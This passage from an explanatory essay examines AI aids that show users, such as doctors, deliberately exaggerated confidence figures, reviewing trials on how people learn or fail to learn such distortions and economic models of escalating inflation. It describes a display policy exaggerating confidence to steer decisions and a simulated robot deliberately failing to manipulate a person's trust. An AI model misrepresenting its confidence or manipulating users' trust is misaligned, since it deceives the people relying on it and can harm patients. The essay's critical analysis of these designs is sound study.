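If the display uses whole percentages, any λ above zero makes 81% and 59% the better choice. The policy stops showing the false 59% once λ passes about 17, and the false 81% once it passes about 33. By setting λ, the developers decide how many correct diagnoses justify a given distortion, and they have to write that decision down. With a small λ, though, the doctor still sees numbers that are wrong by 11 points.

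The ten-point loss from a fixed mapping comes from invented figures, and the real loss may be much smaller. Even the best use of the fact-checkers' own answers in Agarwal and colleagues' study would have added only about two points. No published trial seems to have compared a fixed mapping with a freer policy using the same reward and the same users.

Restricting a language model's output may do more than restricting its inputs. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models normally replied almost at once, with about 294 words. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of expert human debaters, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points. A hospital could similarly limit an aid to a number and one sentence, which would leave less room for misleading detail but also less for findings the doctor needs.

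## What happens when users learn how the display behaves

A doctor who has used an aid for a year may have seen hundreds of its diagnoses turn out right or wrong. If only 60% of those displayed at 80% confidence were right, she may start to read 80% as 60%. The hospital's table would not have changed since the committee approved it, but it would no longer influence her as the committee intended.

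Experiments disagree about how readily people learn this. Some participants corrected a distorted display within minutes, while others never noticed that anything was wrong.

### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. On every trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for a correct judgement. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so watching them closely didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so people could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to whether it was right.

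Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI's confidence. In the standard version, the AI typically showed 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident version added 1 to the log-odds, which raised the typical values to 88% when right and 50% when wrong. The underconfident version subtracted 1, which lowered them to 50% and 12%. The reversed version typically showed 27% for right answers and 73% for wrong ones.

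| Confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident version applies the same shift as the mapping with α = 1 and β = 1, and people learned to correct for it almost completely. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. These people had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but hadn't learned to treat it as a sign that the AI was wrong. This is a reason to require that a mapping keep cases in order, since people may never learn to correct for one that doesn't.

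To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers let general trust b and sensitivity w change after every trial. The surprise is 1 minus the person's belief if the AI was right, and 0 minus that belief if it was wrong. The person then updates both values:

new b = b + rate × surprise

new w = w + rate × surprise × log-odds of displayed confidence

There are four rates, because b and w can change at different speeds and each can respond differently to right and wrong answers. Suppose an average newcomer sees a displayed 90%, reads it as 89%, and the AI is wrong. Her surprise is −0.89. In the overconfident group, the average rates after an error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so her b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and her w from 0.69 to 0.59. She then reads the next 90% as 82%. By the end of the experiment, people in this group read a displayed 60% as about 32%, whereas a newcomer reads it as 71%.

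Unequal learning rates can also make people overcorrect. A doctor might see only diagnoses displayed at 80% confidence, of which 60% are right. If she learns equally fast from right and wrong diagnoses, her estimate of the aid's accuracy settles around 60%. If she learns twice as fast from the wrong ones, it settles around 43%, and she trusts the aid too little.

The task made learning unusually easy. With Li and Steyvers's settings, the AI in the overconfident group was right about 95% of the time when it showed 80%, and about 1% of the time when it showed 60%. Participants only had to find the cutoff between those two displayed values. A doctor has to work out whether a displayed 80% means the AI is right 80% of the time or 60%. She also has her own view of the scan, while these participants had no view of their own.

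### When the distortion is small and nobody gives feedback

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Each group had 42 people, who judged ten photographs, filled in a survey about the AI, and then judged 30 more.

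In the first experiment, participants did not find out which answers were right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5.

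So exaggeration reduced accuracy here, although it had helped with city photographs in Vodrahalli and colleagues' trials. One likely reason is that the advice here was less accurate, so people had less to gain from following it more often. The AI was right on 70% of cases and people alone on 65%. Vodrahalli and colleagues' AI was roughly 80% accurate, and the people whose responses they modelled got 71% of the cities right on their own.

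The second experiment, with another 126 people, added a warning and feedback. Before the first ten photographs, participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each photograph they found out whether they had been right, and after all ten they found out how accurate the AI had been. This time 74% recognised the overconfident AI and 76% the underconfident one.

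But recognising the problem didn't help people decide better. With the overconfident AI, they followed wrong advice less often than in the first experiment but rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which wasn't significantly different from 7.2 and was well below the 12.5 points they now gained with the calibrated AI. They came to distrust the overconfident AI's answers as well as its confidence, even though the answers were right just as often as before.

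The warning may have contributed to this overcorrection. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example was an AI that displays 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten photographs were too few to correct that impression, because an AI that was right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if doctors had the whole table and could look up that a displayed 80% means the AI is right 60% of the time.

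Without the table, a doctor would need to know the outcomes of more than a hundred cases to tell, by the usual standards of a statistical test, whether a displayed 80% means 80% or 70%. To tell whether it means 80% or 60%, she would need about 30. Near the top of the scale, where the mapping shows 95% as 98%, she would need about 200 to detect the difference.

### Misleading labels on logic puzzles

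In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone and then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%. The researchers called a label calibrated if it gave high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one, as on eight puzzles, and miscalibrated if it gave high confidence to a wrong answer or low confidence to a right one, as on seven.

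The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on the puzzles with miscalibrated labels. Fregosi and colleagues present this as a caution against Vodrahalli and colleagues' strategy, because distorted confidence might make people follow bad advice and ignore good advice.

The caution is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence about fixed mappings. It compares puzzles on which the confidence label pointed towards the correct answer with puzzles on which it pointed away. Even a perfectly calibrated display produces some misleading labels, since 20 of every 100 diagnoses displayed at 80% are wrong. And no order-preserving mapping could turn the good labels into the bad ones, because that would require information about which answers were wrong. The experiment does show that people follow a confidence label even when it misleads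 them.

People also rated the advice slightly more useful when the label was calibrated (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have partly sensed the mismatches. But the level of confidence affected ratings more, with confident advice rated 2.48 and hesitant advice 1.87. A vendor who relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore have a reason to make its aid sound more confident.

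### The lasting cost of confident errors

Even if users don't learn the exact mapping, a few bad experiences can change how much they trust an aid. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw an AI answer 60 questions about invented facts, so they couldn't look up the answers. For each question, they judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then saw whether they had judged correctly.

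One group saw sensible confidences throughout. Another saw ten answers with sensible confidences, then five wrong answers with confidences of at least 70%, then 45 more answers with sensible confidences. People who had seen the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and were right in 78% of their judgements, compared with 89%. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2. A third group saw five right answers with confidences of 40% or less. This damaged trust less, but the group still earned only 4.2 cents per question.

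The damage grew with the number of errors. From the nineteenth question on, people earned 207 cents if they had seen no confident errors, 158 if they had seen five and 118 if nine. People's judgement partly recovered. In the group with nine errors, they were right 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% after it, but their bets hardly recovered, rising from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

Distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident errors came only in mathematics or only in trivia, people lowered their bets by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

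An exaggerating mapping makes confident errors more common, because the doctor sees 80% confidence on diagnoses estimated at 60%, including the wrong ones. Exaggeration could therefore make doctors trust a useful aid less than they should. Dhuliawala and colleagues don't think their results contradict those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who didn't study how the effects of altered confidence develop over time. The game in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study lasted less than seven minutes on average, and they suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

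Feedback explains most of the difference between these experiments, and the size and kind of the distortion explain much of the rest:

| Experiment | Feedback | Cases per person | Distortion | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | After every case | 50 | All confidences shifted or reversed | Most corrected for the shifts, but many didn't master the reversal |
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | None | 40 | Average confidence 10 points too high or too low | About a quarter noticed |
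| Li and colleagues, second experiment | On the first 10 cases, with a warning | 40 | The same | About three-quarters noticed, but they decided no better |
| Fregosi and colleagues | None described | 20 | Misleading labels on 7 puzzles | People followed the labels |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | After every case | 60 | One to nine confident errors | People became cautious and stayed cautious |

### Refitting and inflation

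With α = 1 and β = 1, the hospital's screen shows 80% when the estimate is 60%. A doctor who accepts any diagnosis she thinks is at least 75% likely will accept this one if she takes the number at face value. Once she has learned the mapping, she reads 80% as 60% and examines the scan herself, as she would have done if the screen had shown 60%. The exaggeration no longer changes her decision, so any gain from it disappears, although some benefit might remain if a high number still prompts her to take a second look at a scan she has already judged.

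A designer who refits the mapping to experienced doctors will find that it has stopped persuading them. To make them believe 80% again, the designer has to add another 1 to the log-odds. Once they have learned that too, the designer has to add another:

| Added to log-odds | Estimate of 60% | Estimate of 70% | Estimate of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
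| 4 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each refit misleads the doctors who had learned the previous table until they learn the new one. The refits also destroy information, because the screen rounds to whole percentages. In the last row, even a doctor who knows the formula can't tell an estimate of 60% from one of 95%.

The displayed numbers keep rising with each refit because the designer wants doctors to believe 80% when the estimate is 60%. If the designer wanted them to believe the estimate, the numbers would not keep rising, because doctors who had learned the table would already believe 60%.

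Economists have studied the same kind of inflation in other settings. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a financial analyst who wants investors to value a stock more highly than the evidence supports. Some investors know how analysts exaggerate and correct for it, while credulous ones take the forecast literally. In the simplest version, the analyst cares only about the average response. Since the exaggeration affects only credulous investors, it raises the average by their share of the audience times the exaggeration. To raise the average by a chosen amount, the analyst therefore needs:

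exaggeration = desired rise in the average ÷ share of credulous listeners

As more of a hospital's doctors learn how the display behaves, the designer has to add more to the displayed log-odds to get the same average effect, which misleads the remaining credulous doctors more. Suppose the designer wants to raise the doctors' average log-odds by 1. If all of them are credulous, adding 1 is enough. If half are, the designer has to add 2, so an estimate of 60% appears as 92%. The credulous half believe 92%, while the experienced half still believe 60%. If only one in ten is credulous, the designer has to add 10, and the credulous doctors see an estimate of 60% as practically certain.

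Standard theory predicts that if every listener understood the exaggeration, nobody would be deceived on average. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, find that credulous listeners lead to inflated language and biased decisions, but also to more precise information than an entirely strategic audience would receive.

The formula requires a scale with no upper limit, such as log-odds, but a screen that shows whole percentages stops at 100%. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik studies a sender who is penalized for misrepresenting the facts. The sender still exaggerates, and uses the same highest messages for different facts, much as in the last row of the table of refits.

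Kartik and colleagues use their model to explain why regulators might make banks separate their research from their investment business. The separation protects credulous investors without harming sophisticated ones, who can decode the forecasts anyway. A similar argument supports requiring hospitals to show the unaltered estimate. New users would no longer be misled, and doctors who already read a displayed 80% as 60% would lose nothing.

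### Planning with a model of trust

A policy trained over many rounds could anticipate what users will learn and choose each message partly for its effect on their later trust. The clearest example among published systems is a robot. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot arm and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object instead. The team's score depended on the result:

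| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot's planning program used a model in which trust runs from 1 to 7, tends to rise when the robot succeeds, and falls when it fails. People with more trust step in less often, especially for the glass. Chen and colleagues fitted this model to data from 222 people. The robot couldn't observe trust directly, so the program estimated it from what the person did and then chose the action with the best expected score over the whole task. It could therefore choose an action solely for its effect on the person's trust.

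In the tests, 201 people watched videos of the trust-aware robot online, and 20 people worked with it in person. It moved the bottles first and the glass last. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass, and many people stepped in to stop it. With the trust-aware robot, people stepped in for the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person, and the teams scored significantly higher. Both robots always succeeded, so the trust-aware robot earned trust through real successes, on objects where a failure would have mattered little.

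Chen and colleagues then considered a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. They let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. In the resulting plan, the robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in for the glass. These failures happened only in simulation, although the paper's abstract mentions them right after the human studies. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

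Failing on purpose helped the team because failing with all three bottles loses only 0.9 points, while letting this robot take the glass loses 7.8 on average. The deliberate failures are therefore worthwhile if they raise the chance that the person steps in by more than about 12 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the rise would have to be more than 38 percentage points.

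The plan gave people good reason to doubt the robot, but the evidence was faked. Chen and colleagues point out that the arm couldn't speak, so it had no direct way to warn anyone. A confidence display can warn users directly by showing 10%. Chen and colleagues also assumed that people wouldn't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who discovered the trick might stop treating a dropped bottle as evidence.

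Later research suggests that the model of the user matters a great deal. *ToP-ToM* (2023) compared two kinds of distrustful people, those who ignore a robot's advice and those who do the opposite. The robot sometimes behaved manipulatively, which harmed its long-term relationship with the person, so the researchers had to develop another policy. The second kind of person could invite manipulation because the robot can steer them by recommending the wrong action, and so gains little by winning back their trust.

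Chen and colleagues' robot didn't display any confidences, so its behaviour only suggests how AI decision aids might behave. But rewarding a display policy over many rounds would similarly favour keeping its displays credible. Suppose the policy shows 80% on 100 diagnoses. Its actual estimate is 80% for 90 of them and 60% for the other ten, which it exaggerates because it predicts that the doctor would otherwise wrongly reject them. About 78 of the 100 diagnoses will be right. The doctor would need to know the outcomes of roughly 2,500 such diagnoses to distinguish that rate from 80%. With the fixed mapping, every displayed 80% means 60%, so the doctor could detect the exaggeration from about 30 outcomes.

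### Which claims about stability survive

A fixed mapping is still predictable, and this matters more once users gain experience. Because the same estimate always gets the same number, whatever a doctor learns about 80% this month will still hold next month. She can't learn such a rule if the policy exaggerates selectively. But a mapping loses this advantage if the hospital keeps refitting it, because each change makes her experience out of date.

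Leaving a mapping unchanged doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured its benefit on people who received no feedback on individual questions, so their results apply best to newcomers and to users who never find out how the aid performed. If users can learn how the display behaves, a hospital would have to test the mapping again on doctors who have experience with the aid.

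Users of many real aids get little feedback, which is why Li and colleagues withheld it during the 30 main photographs in both experiments. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An exaggerated confidence number could therefore keep its effect for a long time, but only because users go on believing it. The exaggeration can even slow users in learning that the number is too high. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis shown at 80% confidence without reading the scan loses her best chance to notice if the diagnosis is wrong.
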